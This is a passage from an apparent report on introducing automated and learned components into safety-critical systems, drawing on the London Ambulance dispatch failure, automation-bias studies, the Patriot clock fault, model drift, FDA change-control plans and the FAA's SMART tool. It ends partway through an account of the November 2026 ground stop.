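The November crash is a lesson about haste rather than automated dispatch, since people were choosing the ambulances at the time. The service had rushed to add printers so it would have something to show on its published launch date, and it never tested the backup with them. Haste also explains much of the poor preparation for October. Nobody calculated whether the radio channels could carry the extra messages. Many staff had trained for the original launch date and had forgotten much of their training by the time they needed it. With another year and a competent project manager, the service could probably have fixed all of these problems.

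Automatic allocation needed almost perfect information about hundreds of moving vehicles, but radio in a large city will always lose some signals. More time would not have removed this basic difficulty. The new arrangement also made errors harder for people to correct. Staff who chose ambulances had previously worked next to radio operators, with the same notes in front of them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes a similar risk in air traffic control, where automating one task can disrupt how people coordinate through shared records. It adds that a tool may lack information that the controller has.

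London's software followed rules that programmers wrote, so its failure does not show how accurate learned models are. But the loop began with bad position data and would affect any program that relied on that data. A learned dispatcher might perform better if it learned which signals were unreliable, but it could also learn to make poor choices from records with wrong positions. Comparing its proposals with the choices of experienced staff for a few weeks would probably expose many of the errors before they affected a patient.

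The inquiry team still supported computer dispatch and recommended building it in steps over up to four years. Call taking would come back first, with printed forms. Next, staff would get reliable vehicle information but keep choosing vehicles by their own judgement. The computer would suggest ambulances only in a later step, and call takers could send one directly only after everyone had complete confidence in the suggestions.

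### The replacement

The service followed the general idea but took much longer over the first step. According to McGrath's *The Golden Circle*, its new IT director began with the wiring and the emergency telephone system, which were less likely to fail publicly. Work on a computer system for call taking only began in April 1995. The first version had three data-entry screens, yet it took nearly nine months because the developers showed staff prototypes and worked at a pace everyone could manage. They deliberately included some sceptics in the user group. When the launch slipped to December, control room staff objected to learning a new system just before New Year's Eve, their busiest night, so the service waited until January 1996.

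The system stayed in use. In the last quarter of 1996, ambulances reached 36 percent of emergencies within eight minutes, up from an average of 16 percent in 1995. The proportion reached within 14 minutes rose from 74 to 91 percent. The service also had more money and was reorganizing its rosters and staffing, so the system doesn't account for all of the improvement. Fitzgerald and Russo (2005), in *The turnaround of the London Ambulance Service Computer-Aided Despatch system (LASCAD)*, attribute the system's success to thorough testing, a simple phased launch and a schedule that depended on user acceptance, among other things. At the end of 2001, people still chose which ambulances to send.

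The service later went back to that system when its replacement failed. In June 2011 it switched to CommandPoint, which The Register (2012) reports slowed down and failed after a few hours. One death was reportedly linked to the delays. Staff used pen and paper until engineers could restart the old system. According to Digital Health's *LAS gets CommandPoint live* (2012), the service then handled real emergency calls through CommandPoint in three live tests before switching over permanently at 3 a.m. on 28 March 2012.

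London eventually got automatic dispatch. In Computer Weekly's *CIO interview*, Ross Fullerton, who became the ambulance service's chief information officer in 2017, describes a call in which an ambulance was on its way five seconds after someone answered the phone. The computer had picked out key words, chosen the vehicle and sent it without further human involvement. One fast call is little evidence about the error rate, but it suggests that automatic dispatch was premature in 1992 rather than impossible.

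### What staff do with advice that is wrong

London's staged plan depended on people judging the computer's suggestions, and so does the town's limited trial. Recent experiments on how people judge such suggestions mostly involve clinicians, because researchers can give them cases with known answers.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians to answer dermatology questions, then showed them an AI tool's answer with its sources and let them change their answers. In an older experiment, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarizes, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with a suggested rating for each. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* measured how people's reading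 of medical images changed after they saw an AI's decision and a heat map.

| Experiment | When the advice was right | When the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Chanda and colleagues | Physicians who had been wrong adopted it in 64 percent of cases | Physicians who had been right gave up their own answer in 35 percent of cases |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Radiologists rated about 80 to 82 percent of mammograms correctly | They rated 20 percent correctly if inexperienced and 46 percent if very experienced |
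| Radiography study | Accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points | Accuracy fell by 4.8 points, and by 9.6 among students |

With the tool, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent over 736 answers, as they corrected 110 mistakes and abandoned 23 correct answers. But when the tool gave a wrong answer and they thought one of its sources supported it, they kept their own correct answer in only 8 of 23 cases, compared with 23 of 25 when they thought no source did. The researchers did not assign the supporting sources at random, so harder questions may explain some of the difference. Even so, an owner shouldn't assume that adding explanations to a recommendation will help staff catch its errors.

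The mammogram results are probably worse than they would be in normal practice, because the fake product was wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a more reassuring result from a randomized trial. The AI's displayed answer was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 readings, and pathologists adopted the wrong answer in 12 of those. That is 0.2 percent of all readings, but 10 percent of those in which the AI was wrong. An owner needs both figures, because the 0.2 percent would rise if the model became less accurate.

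Training people about AI does not solve the problem either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI course worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT if they wished. Because use was optional, any harm came from voluntary reliance, which *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* set out to measure. About 70 percent consulted ChatGPT, and those who received deliberately flawed suggestions scored significantly lower than those who received error-free ones.

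*Beyond AI advice* (2026) analysed ten datasets and concluded that people mainly struggle to tell correct advice from incorrect. Collecting the person's judgement and the AI's separately, then combining them, gave better results than showing people the advice. However, people who saw the advice were better at rejecting it when it was wrong. This had little effect on the average because wrong advice that contradicted them was uncommon. In a plant where one bad decision can make people ill, those uncommon cases should be given more weight than they get in an average.

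There is less evidence about operators and controllers. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* simulated air traffic control with 204 university students. *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer* used a realistic air traffic sector and included a phase with faulty automation, but the exercise lasted only 24 minutes. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* tested trained military operators, but when they were tired it tested them only with the automated aid, so the aid's effect is hard to isolate. None of these designs can show how five years of relying on a tool affects a controller's skills.

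### Time, practice and fallback drills

Human approval is weak protection when checking takes longer than the job allows. Suppose an operator at the water works needs a 15-minute laboratory test to check each dose. Checking all 24 of the program's hourly doses would take six hours a day, so an operator with other work will check a few and accept the rest. In London on 26 October, staff were supposed to correct the computer's mistakes, but its messages scrolled past faster than they could read them.

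An operator also needs a good idea of the right answer. Someone who has set thousands of doses may sense that 1.8 is too low for today's river before any test comes back. That sense fades without practice. If five operators share two decisions a day, each makes about 146 a year, and after the program takes over they make none. One day a week of manual dosing would give each about 21 a year. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI*, some air traffic control tools spare controllers from working out flight paths in their heads. Those controllers could lose that skill too, and they would need it most when the tool was wrong.

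The share of errors that operators catch could matter a great deal to the town's safety case. A program that just meets its target produces a dangerously low dose about every 14 months. If operators catch nine out of ten, one gets past them about every 11 years. If they catch only 35 percent, which is how often the physicians resisted wrong answers that seemed to have support, one gets past them about every 21 months. Water operators may do better or worse than physicians, so the managers need the simulator test. If operators do poorly on it, the managers should rely more on the limiter and the fallback and claim less protection from human approval.

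Fallback plans are of little use if staff haven't practised them. London Ambulance Service's *Report on the New Year’s Day 2017 Computer Aided Dispatch system outage* (2017) describes extensive contingency plans for IT failures, and Fullerton told Computer Weekly that the control room now regularly works on paper while leaving the computers running. If one of these drills goes badly, staff can return to their screens.

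The town could use its weekly manual day in the same way. Some manual shifts should be at night or at weekends, with the usual number of people on duty. Engineers should occasionally switch off the program without telling the operators the exact time, and measure how long the operators take to notice and set a sensible dose. A drill also tests the equipment needed for manual work. When London withdrew its system in 1992, it had already removed the conveyor belts that carried the paper forms, and McGrath reports that it had to employ people to run around the room with the forms.

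The town should therefore remove little in the last stage. It can get the labour saving by ending the daily routine of laboratory tests and manual doses, but it has to keep the conventional controller as the fallback, along with the laboratory equipment and enough manual practice to use it.

### The case for moving faster

Caution can also lead to deaths, and London has an example of that too. In June 1994, while the control room still worked by hand, eleven-year-old Nasima Begum died of complications from a kidney condition after waiting 53 minutes for an ambulance. The official inquiry found unusually high demand that day, weak management and badly distributed staff. It also criticized an almost complete lack of modern technology. A committee of MPs later objected to the ambulance service's plan to take five years over a new computer system.

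The objection is fair, but London was slow mainly because it began the first stage so late. In 1993 the inquiry team thought the service could restore computer call taking within two or three months if the existing software passed its quality checks. Staff tried to keep it going but found the printing too unreliable, and worked on paper until 1996. A small, well-tested call-taking system in 1993 or 1994 would have been faster and more cautious than what the service did.

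The rushed launches did not save time either. After the 1992 launch, there was no working computer system for more than three years, and after the 2011 launch, the old system was used for another nine months. ERAM's rollout was also delayed after the FAA accepted immature software.

Staged use helps most when an owner can deliver the urgent part first. At the water works, the new control computers are already running, so testing the dosing program does not prolong the risks of the 1998 equipment. The remaining danger is from storms. If a storm warning would prevent half of an average loss of £50,000 a year, delaying it by a year costs about £25,000. Automatic dosing would save only an extra £8,000 a year on chemicals, before its running costs. The town should test the warning on past storms and give it to operators as soon as it passes, while automatic dosing stays in shadow mode.

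Some changes are harder to introduce in stages. Two dispatch systems can't both send the same ambulance, and running an old and a new system side by side requires extra staff and keeps the old equipment in use. The owner can still start with one district or a few quiet hours, provided they test the new system separately in busy hours later.

Each stage also needs a decision date, or a trial can continue for years because nobody wants to end it. The town might allow two years from the start of shadow running. If the program has not qualified for wider use by then, the managers should drop the automatic dosing and keep the storm warning.

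## Controlling growth after the component is in use

Suppose the dosing program qualifies, and for three years it sets the town's chlorine dose in ordinary weather while operators take over in storms. The safety case still describes the program as it was on the first day. By now staff may use it differently, the river may have changed, and the supplier may have delivered two new versions. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other machines controlled by learned software, warns that a well-supported safety claim can lapse when the software, calibration, human behaviour or task changes. This can happen without anyone making a decision, so the managers need measurable signs of such changes.

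### Four ways to outgrow an approval

Staff may start to follow advice by default. During the trial, operators wrote down their own dose before looking at the program's. If the two nearly always agree, some operators will start to look first and copy, which in effect gives the program direct control. The signs are a falling override rate and a shorter time between recommendation and acceptance. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* includes both among the measures that hospitals could track. A falling override rate is ambiguous by itself, because the program may have improved. But if operators used to take two minutes to accept a dose and now take four seconds, they have stopped checking.

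The program may also run in new conditions. In a dry summer, the town might draw water from a second river that was not in the training data. To detect this, the program should automatically log the share of hours that fall outside the operating envelope. If that share rises from 1 percent to 6 percent in a year, the use has grown even though nobody has changed the software. Suppliers can encourage this growth. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, cite a review which found that nearly a fifth of AI medical devices on the American market were described as having capabilities beyond their cleared uses.

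Retraining or a supplier's update can change the program. To detect changes, engineers can calculate a short code, called a hash, from the program's files and compare it with the approved version's hash. If the program runs on the supplier's computers, the town can't see the files, but it can send in the same 200 hours of old readings every week and check that the answers haven't changed.

Finally, other systems may begin to depend on the output. The purchasing office might order chlorine from the program's forecasts, or an engineer might use its doses to set an alarm threshold. An error then has effects that the safety case doesn't cover. Signs include new connections in the network log and complaints from unexpected users when the program stops. Zheng and colleagues recommend writing a specification for each such connection that states the assumptions behind the data, and issuing a new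 version whenever the model, its training data or its operating conditions change.

### The Patriot at Dhahran

The best-documented case of growth in use involves a system with no learned components. The Patriot is a mobile air defence system that tracks targets by radar and fires missiles at them. The US Army designed it for use in Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about Mach 2, and expected it to run for only a few hours at one site before moving. In the 1991 Gulf War, the Army used it against Iraqi Scud missiles, which flew at about Mach 5, and generally kept it in permanent positions.

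GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) explains why this mattered. After the radar detected a possible Scud, the computer predicted where the missile would be next and processed signals only from that area, called the range gate. The prediction depended on the missile's speed and the time on the system's clock. The clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, and the computer lost a little precision when it converted the count with 24-bit arithmetic. The error grew by about 0.0034 seconds for every hour the system ran.

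shift in the range gate = clock error × target speed

After 100 hours the clock error was 0.3433 seconds. For a target moving at 2,000 metres per second, the speed inferred from GAO's figures, this put the range gate 687 metres out of place. In the use the designers had in mind, tracking an aircraft at Mach 2 after four hours of running, the same fault would have been almost harmless, with a shift of about 9 metres. The shift was about 75 times larger because the target was three times as fast and the system had been running 25 times as long.

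On 11 February 1991, two weeks before the failure, the Army's Patriot project office received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20 percent after eight hours. Officials assumed that other users did not run the system for that long, but they corrected the software anyway and released the new version on 16 February. They did not use the data to work out when the system would stop tracking. It would lose a Scud at a shift of 50 percent, which by proportion would take about 20 hours. On 21 February the office warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was.

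On 25 February, a Patriot battery in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, had been running for more than 100 hours when a Scud arrived. The battery did not engage the missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 Americans. The corrected software reached Dhahran the next day. Army officials blamed the delay on the time needed to arrange transport in wartime.

Restarting the system reset the clock and took 60 to 90 seconds. An order on 11 February to restart every eight hours would have kept the range gate close enough to track the Scud, though the Patriot might still have missed it. When an owner finds a fault like this, temporarily limiting the system's use can be much faster than releasing a new version.

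The Army had openly decided to use the Patriot against a new target, and it modified the software six times for that purpose. It made no such decision to lengthen the running time, which grew because the batteries stayed in one place. American commanders had declined to attach data recorders because they feared the recorders would shut the system down, but Israeli commanders used them and found the problem.

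This is a single wartime case, and its error grew at an unusually steady rate. A learned component seldom loses accuracy at a constant rate, so its owner could not extrapolate as easily from eight hours to 20. But with any kind of software, an organization could make the same mistake of relying on an assumption about use without checking it.

### Drift in a model that nobody changed

A learned component can become less useful even if its software and its job stay the same. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) examines a model that the US Veterans Health Administration has used since January 2019. Every week, the model estimates more than five million veterans' individual risk of death or hospitalization within 90 days. Its developers trained it on records from 2016.

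Of the tenth of veterans with the highest scores, 18.3 percent died or entered hospital within the 90 days in the 2016 data, compared with 14.3 percent for the 2020 scores. The researchers estimate that this drop added 18,288 false positives. They found no significant drift between the 2016 and 2018 scores, and most of the changes in the model's inputs came around the start of the pandemic.

The loss is real, but the model may not have become less accurate at identifying veterans at risk. Over the same period, the share of all veterans who died or entered hospital fell from 3.8 to 3.0 percent. The group always contains a tenth of the veterans, so it includes more false positives when fewer people fall seriously ill. The model still identified about 48 percent of those who died or entered hospital. Retraining it without the inputs that had shifted most or mattered most did not reduce the drift.

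The town's storm warning could have a similar problem. If storms became rarer, a larger share of its alarms would be false even if it recognized storms as well as ever. Operators would trust it less, and retraining might not help. Engineers should therefore track both how often storms occur and how often the warning is right.

Kolla and colleagues detected the drift by recalculating old scores and comparing them with the patients' outcomes. They began the analysis in January 2023, almost two years after the last of those outcomes. Waiting for incident reports would be even less reliable. *AEGIS* points out that the American database of medical device incidents can't capture gradual degradation, because such degradation is not a reportable event.

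In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four AI systems in a large healthcare organization, none of which anyone retrained or adjusted during the study. Missing inputs and late data gave warning of trouble before confirmed outcomes arrived. The systems' risk estimates also often became unreliable before their ability to rank patients detectably declined. The study covers only four systems from one organization, so it supports watching for these signs but not using its results to set thresholds.

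The water works can detect drift more easily than a hospital can, because its residual instrument measures the result of each dose after 45 minutes. Engineers can compare predicted and actual residuals every day. If the program's doses leave an average residual of 0.80 in the first year and 0.72 in the third, they have evidence of drift long before anyone falls ill.

### Approving updates in advance

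An owner who finds drift will often want to retrain the model. If every new version needs a full assessment, a worn-out model may stay in service for months. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a way to approve some updates before they exist, called a predetermined change control plan. Congress gave such plans a legal basis in December 2022. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains how they work for AI, and the FDA's August 2025 edition keeps the same three parts, which make up the first three steps here:

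1. The manufacturer describes each change it plans to make and the performance it expects afterwards.
2. It writes a protocol for handling the data, retraining the model, testing the new version and releasing it. The protocol includes the pass marks, so nobody can choose them after seeing the results.
3. It assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how it will reduce the risks. According to Sidley's *Global Life Sciences Update* (2023), the draft guidance also called for the effect of one change on another and the collective impact of them all.
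4. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device and authorizes both.
5. When an update is ready, the manufacturer checks that the plan covers it and follows the protocol. If the update passes, the manufacturer records it, releases it and informs users in the way the plan sets out. It does not need to apply again.

A manufacturer will probably need a new application for a significant change that is missing from the plan or fails one of the plan's tests, and for a change to the plan itself. Wilson Sonsini's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* reports that the FDA generally considers major changes to a device's intended use, such as extending it to a new group of patients, unsuitable for a plan. A manufacturer that departs from its plan can face seizure of the product or a court order.

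An update to Fibresolve, an IMVARIA program that helps doctors recognize a lung-scarring disease from chest scans, shows how a new version can be tested. The second version also considers the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for IMVARIA, report in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* that the new version had to meet the original performance targets and be no more than ten percentage points worse than the first version. On the same 300 patients, the share of disease cases it detected rose from 41.0 to 44.6 percent, and the share of other patients it correctly ruled out rose from 86.6 to 88.0 percent. The range of uncertainty for the change in detection ran from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 9.1, so the update passed but may not be an improvement. The first version remains as a fallback for patients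 with no lung-capacity measurement.

A ten-point margin would be dangerous if each version were compared only with the one before, because each update in a series could lose a few points and still pass. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) calls this "bio-creep". In its simulations, accuracy regularly declined under approval policies that didn't control the overall rate of errors. Stricter policies limited the decline while still approving most of the useful changes. IMVARIA's fixed targets and its comparison with the version the FDA authorized also guard against bio-creep. Similarly, when a manufacturer seeks clearance for a new device by comparing it with an older one, the FDA requires the comparison to use the older device as it was before any updates under its plan.

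Few manufacturers use these plans. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Dabek and colleagues found plans for 43 of the 794 AI devices authorized from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4 percent. Public documents for 72 percent of the plans covered all four elements the researchers looked for: a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and a way to notify users. Almarie and colleagues counted 28 plans among 168 devices in 2024 alone, or 16.7 percent. The two counts are hard to reconcile, since the second would leave only 15 plans for the other two years. The researchers may have used different definitions, but by either count most devices have no plan.

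Dabek and colleagues call this a missed opportunity and say that the barriers remain unidentified. One probable barrier is that a plan only covers changes the manufacturer can foresee. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* notes that foreseeing changes is often impossible for innovative products. The time a plan saves is also limited. Almarie and colleagues found that the most common type of FDA review took a median of 151 days, and a manufacturer that updates its product every three years might prefer that review to writing a plan.

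### Whether the method suits infrastructure

For infrastructure, the most useful part of the method is agreeing on the changes and pass marks in advance. The statistical tests are harder to copy. The FDA says that test data should generally come from several sites other than those that supplied the training data, but the town has only one water works. Fibresolve's test included 83 patients with the disease, yet the true detection rate could still be anywhere from 34 to 55 percent. At three storms a year, the town would need 28 years to collect 83 storms.

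Testing can also be dangerous. A company can try a new version on stored scans without affecting a patient. The water works can do much the same with stored readings, but a grid operator can't cause a blackout to see how a new model responds. A plan for infrastructure should therefore include only updates that engineers can test first on old records or a simulator, and then in shadow mode beside the current version.

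Yearly retraining with the same inputs, envelope and limits would be a suitable change to include in the town's plan. Using the program in storms, drawing from a second river or loosening the limiter would still need a full assessment. The town could ask an independent assessor to approve the plan, since the town's regulator may have no procedure for doing so. A company with many plants is in a better position because it can introduce an update at the plant with the largest safety margins and wait a season before extending it to others.

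*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that a substantial modification to a high-risk AI system normally requires a new conformity assessment, unless the provider defined the change during the first one. The Act's high-risk category also includes safety components in the supply of water, gas and electricity. However, the law doesn't specify how detailed the advance description must be, so a vague description could allow the growth it is supposed to control.

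### Five minor updates

Suppose the town approves the dosing program at the earlier hazard rate of 0.0008 accidents a year, with 0.8 demands a year on the chlorine trip. Each later update makes the program run slightly closer to the high limit and raises the hazard rate by 10 percent. The managers compare each version with the previous one and treat an increase of up to 10 percent as minor.

| Version | Demands on the trip per year | Average time between accidents | Increase since approval |
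|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 0.80 | 1,250 years | None |
| Update 1 | 0.88 | 1,136 years | 10% |
| Update 2 | 0.97 | 1,033 years | 21% |
| Update 3 | 1.06 | 939 years | 33% |
| Update 4 | 1.17 | 854 years | 46% |
| Update 5 | 1.29 | 776 years | 61% |

hazard rate after five updates = 0.0008 × 1.1⁵ = 0.0013 a year

Each of the five updates passes on its own, but together they raise the hazard rate by 61 percent. The third also pushes demands on the trip above one a year, the point at which IEC 61508 changes how it measures protection. An assessor applying the railway rule on additionality would catch this series if they counted all five updates together. The growth of MCAS shows that changes within a single project need the same check.

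The managers could limit the total increase in the hazard rate since the last full assessment. If the limit were 20 percent, the second update would trigger a new assessment. Five equal updates would stay within the limit only if each raised the hazard rate by no more than 3.7 percent, because 1.037⁵ is about 1.2.

Comparing with the approved version also makes the increase easier to detect. Engineers estimate the increase by counting how often the residual comes close to the trip's limit. By a rough statistical test with equal periods of observation, they would need more than 800 of these events under the old version to distinguish a 10 percent rise from chance, but only about 30 to distinguish a 61 percent rise. A small increase may therefore be accepted because nobody can detect it, even though the total increase since approval is large enough to measure.

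### Keeping the approval and the use together

The town needs a fixed statement of permitted use, short enough for operators to remember. It could allow the program to set an hourly chlorine target when the river is between 4 and 20 degrees and the storm alarm is silent, and allow only the dosing controller and the operators to use its output. It should also list the conditions assumed in the safety case, such as monthly calibration of the chlorine instruments. Conditions should be numerical where possible. "Do not run for more than eight hours without a restart" would have been far more useful at Dhahran than a warning about very long run times.

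Alongside this statement, the managers should keep a cumulative risk record. Each entry describes a change, its estimated effect on each hazard and the total since the last full assessment. The record should include changes in how the component is used as well as updates to it. If operators stop checking doses, for example, the managers have to lower their estimate of how many bad doses the operators catch, even though the program is the same. An update that makes the plant safer can reduce the total, but only if the evidence for it is as good as the managers would demand for an increase.

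The record is only reliable if everyone knows which version is running. Version control should cover the model, its training data, its settings file and the code around it. The supplier's contract should forbid updates without the town's consent. Engineers should keep the previous version ready to run and check that it still works with the current sensors.

These controls can fail unnoticed if nobody reviews them, so the approval should have an expiry date. The town might approve the program for two years and start the review six months before the end. The reviewers would examine the override times, the hours outside the envelope, the predicted and actual residuals, and the cumulative total, then decide whether they would approve the program as staff use it now. If they don't renew the approval in time, the conventional controller takes over the dosing.

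An expiry date could remove a useful component because of late paperwork. Where the fallback is much more dangerous than the component, the managers should arrange a short extension under tighter limits. At the water works, a lapse would do little harm, since the retuned controller loses only a little of the saving on chemicals. Renewal can also become a formality. Including someone from outside the works helps, as does requiring a reason to renew rather than a reason to stop.

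### Taking the component out

An expiry date has little effect if the works can no longer manage without the program. The manual drills test whether operators can set a dose, but they may be too short to expose other users. A purchasing office that reads the forecasts every Friday won't notice if the program is off only on Tuesday. Once a year, in settled weather, engineers should turn the program off for two weeks and let the conventional controller set the dose. Managers can identify other users from their complaints, then assess each connection and permit or remove it.

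The managers might remove the program for good because the total risk has passed its limit, the supplier has stopped supporting it or the saving no longer covers the upkeep. Removal is a change like any other, so it starts with an impact analysis. The town could then proceed in this order:

1. Give each permitted user another source of information and a date for switching to it.
2. Restore any laboratory checks that staff have dropped, and make sure that every shift can do them.
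3. Move the dosing to the conventional controller, but leave the program in shadow mode for one season in case the town needs it back.
4. Disconnect the program from the dosing controls and close the supplier's remote access.
5. Retest the alarms and the trip, then update the safety case.
6. Store the final version, its settings and its logs so that investigators can examine them after a later incident.

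If the town tested the trip more often because of the program, it should keep doing so until the engineers' counts show that the residual approaches the limit as rarely as it did before the town installed the program. They can then return to testing the trip every 12 weeks.

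## The FAA's AI traffic-planning tool judged by these steps

The FAA faced a real version of the town's choice in 2026, when it began planning air traffic with an AI tool called SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) while a contractor was still replacing the old communications network underneath. Between late September and mid-November, SMART's coverage grew from three airports to the whole country, House Democrats asked for an audit, and a failure in the network stopped most departures nationwide. Officials say SMART played no part in the failure, and the evidence so far supports them. The public record is less clear about how much the tool helps and who checked it.

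### From contract to nationwide use

The FAA's contract for SMART dates from June 2026 and is worth $875 million over 12 years. The contract also pays for a new data system, so press reports that call SMART an $875 million tool probably overstate its price. As of June, a demonstration was possible in September (Ryan, *FAA SMART Airspace Tool Could Demo In September*, 2026).

The FAA went beyond a demonstration and began using SMART on 21 September in the Washington region, which has three major airports. Three days earlier, *F.A.A. to Roll Out New A.I. Tool for Washington Airports* (Kavi and Demirjian, 2026) had reported that nationwide deployment was expected by 2028 and that the phased rollout would let the administration assess how much the tool helped. But on 10 November, seven weeks after first use, the FAA extended SMART to the airspace of all 22 en-route centres. *FAA expands SMART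 air traffic tool* (Pope, 2026) reports that lawmakers had by then asked for a pause in the Washington rollout.

There may be a good reason for the speed. One team near Washington runs SMART, so the FAA may not have needed to install much at each centre. The 2028 date may also have referred to something larger than geographical coverage. Still, seven weeks of autumn weather, with no summer thunderstorms and little or no snow, is a small sample for a tool used mainly to plan around weather.

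### How a recommendation reaches a controller

Controllers keep individual aircraft apart, minute by minute. Traffic managers work further ahead and decide, for example, how many flights an area can take that afternoon. SMART is mainly for the second job. ABC News' *Questions around FAA's new SMART AI system* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes how its advice travels:

1. The platform collects about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths, traffic flow and controller staffing.
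2. Its software combines them into a picture of the expected traffic, the capacity available for it, and the places where storms or crowding are likely to cause delays.
3. Specialists at a single site near Washington study the results and send recommendations to the FAA's command centre.
4. The command centre relays them to controllers around the country.
5. The controllers consider them.

This makes SMART an advisory function, with three groups of people between the software and the aircraft. They don't all provide the same protection. A controller can see whether a proposed route would bring an aircraft too close to another, but is in a poor position to judge whether the route will avoid congestion two hours later. Controllers are therefore fairly good at catching dangerous recommendations but poor at catching wasteful ones. Each group may also assume that the previous one checked the route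 carefully.

The accounts differ in an important way about what SMART predicts. The FAA describes it as a planning tool that finds other routes before an area becomes too congested. Kavi and Demirjian quote a description of SMART as able to "identify potential conflicts before they occur." For a planning tool, a "conflict" might only mean that too many flights are due in the same airspace at the same time. To a controller, though, it means that two aircraft are on course to come closer than the rules allow. Their article also mentions the midair collision near Washington in January 2025 that killed 67 people, so a reader could easily conclude that SMART helps to prevent collisions.

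The two meanings would require very different amounts of evidence. If a congestion forecast is wrong, flights run late and controllers have more work. If staff come to rely on a tool to predict when aircraft will get too close and it misses a case, people could die. The FAA could settle the matter by adding one sentence to a public statement of permitted use, saying that nobody may rely on SMART to keep aircraft apart.

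A planning tool can still affect safety. According to a government fact sheet quoted by ABC News, the FAA closes bad-weather airspace in "large, rectangular boxes," though storms are irregular and often have gaps that aircraft could safely use. SMART is supposed to give staff a clearer picture. Using those gaps would save time but put aircraft nearer to the storms, so a forecast error would matter more. Pilots can refuse a route, and airliners carry weather radar, but the FAA would still need to track how often crews turn away from a gap that has closed, much as the town's engineers count how often the chlorine residual approaches the trip's limit.

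### What 180 flights can show

The FAA credits SMART with helping to find new routes for 180 flights during the first test around Washington. By the FAA's figures, each flight took 10 minutes less on average and burned 80 fewer gallons of fuel, for a total saving of 30 hours of flying time and 14,400 gallons.

L3Harris, the contractor that runs the FAA's communications network, puts US traffic at 45,000 flights a day on its page *FAA Telecommunications Infrastructure (FTI)*. If the test lasted the full 50 days until the national launch, about 2.25 million flights took place nationwide, and SMART helped one in 12,500 of them. This comparison understates SMART's effect, since the test covered only one region. If the three Washington airports together handle 2,000 flights a day, an illustrative figure, the share is about one in 560.

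A small share could still justify the cost. Suppose a minute of flying costs an airline $100, including fuel, so that each rerouted flight saves $1,000:

flights needed = ($875 million ÷ 12 years) ÷ $1,000 = about 73,000 a year, or 200 a day

That is less than half a percent of US flights. In the test, SMART helped about 3.6 flights a day. At the same share of traffic, it would help about 81 a day nationwide, enough to cover roughly 40 percent of the contract's cost. Summer storms might raise that number considerably, and part of the contract pays for the data system. The early figures therefore don't show that the tool has failed or that it will pay for itself.

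All of this assumes that SMART caused the whole saving, which depends on what the FAA compared the 180 flights with. There are at least three possibilities:

- **The original flight plan.** Traffic managers rerouted aircraft around storms long before SMART, so this comparison would credit the tool with work they might have done anyway.
- **Similar flights on other days.** This is better, but the weather has to match closely.
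- **What the same staff would have done on the same day without SMART.** This is the comparison that matters, and the reported figures leave open whether the FAA made it.

If staff would have found half of the saving themselves, SMART would need to help 400 flights a day to cover the cost of the contract. The average over the 180 rerouted flights also leaves out any delays to other flights, which may have to wait when 20 aircraft move to a new route.

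The FAA's best example is a flight from Tampa to Dallas that reportedly arrived 42 minutes sooner because of SMART. The usual route between those cities runs along or across the Gulf, far from Washington. Either SMART was already influencing traffic far outside the test region, or the example does not come from the regional test. An auditor could learn what operating envelope the FAA was actually testing by finding out which is true.

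The FAA could have run a better trial without much difficulty. Before the national launch, it could have used SMART on alternate days in one region, as the researchers did in the cooling trials, and counted delays to every flight there, including those the tool didn't reroute. Now that SMART covers the whole country, the agency would have to withhold it from some areas to get the same comparison, which it could still do for a few months.

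### The ground stop of 13 November

On Friday 13 November, three days after the national launch, controllers at 17 of the 22 en-route centres began receiving unreliable radar data and radio communications. The FAA stopped most departures for more than four hours, the longest nationwide ground stop since September 2001. According to Ryan's *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026), more than 3,500 aircraft were in the air at the time, and the FAA never completely lost radar or communications.

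That evening, officials blamed overloaded switches and routers in the ageing telecommunications network. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said recently installed digital equipment had kept working. When asked about SMART, he said it only makes recommendations and has no connection to STARS or ERAM, the main systems controllers use.

The explanation changed on 1 December, when the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, testified to a House subcommittee. Bedford's account appears in Associated Press' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026) and in NPR's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026). Hanson (2026), in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, adds details from the FAA's published answers. Together they give this sequence:

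1. On 21 October, an L3Harris technician tried to install a new communications device in El Dorado, Arkansas, and failed.
2. The technician came back on 13 November. The main fibre line had a fault that the technician didn't know about, and it prevented the device from configuring properly.
3. The technician forced the change through. This set off a flood of signals over a backup copper line, with roughly 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds.
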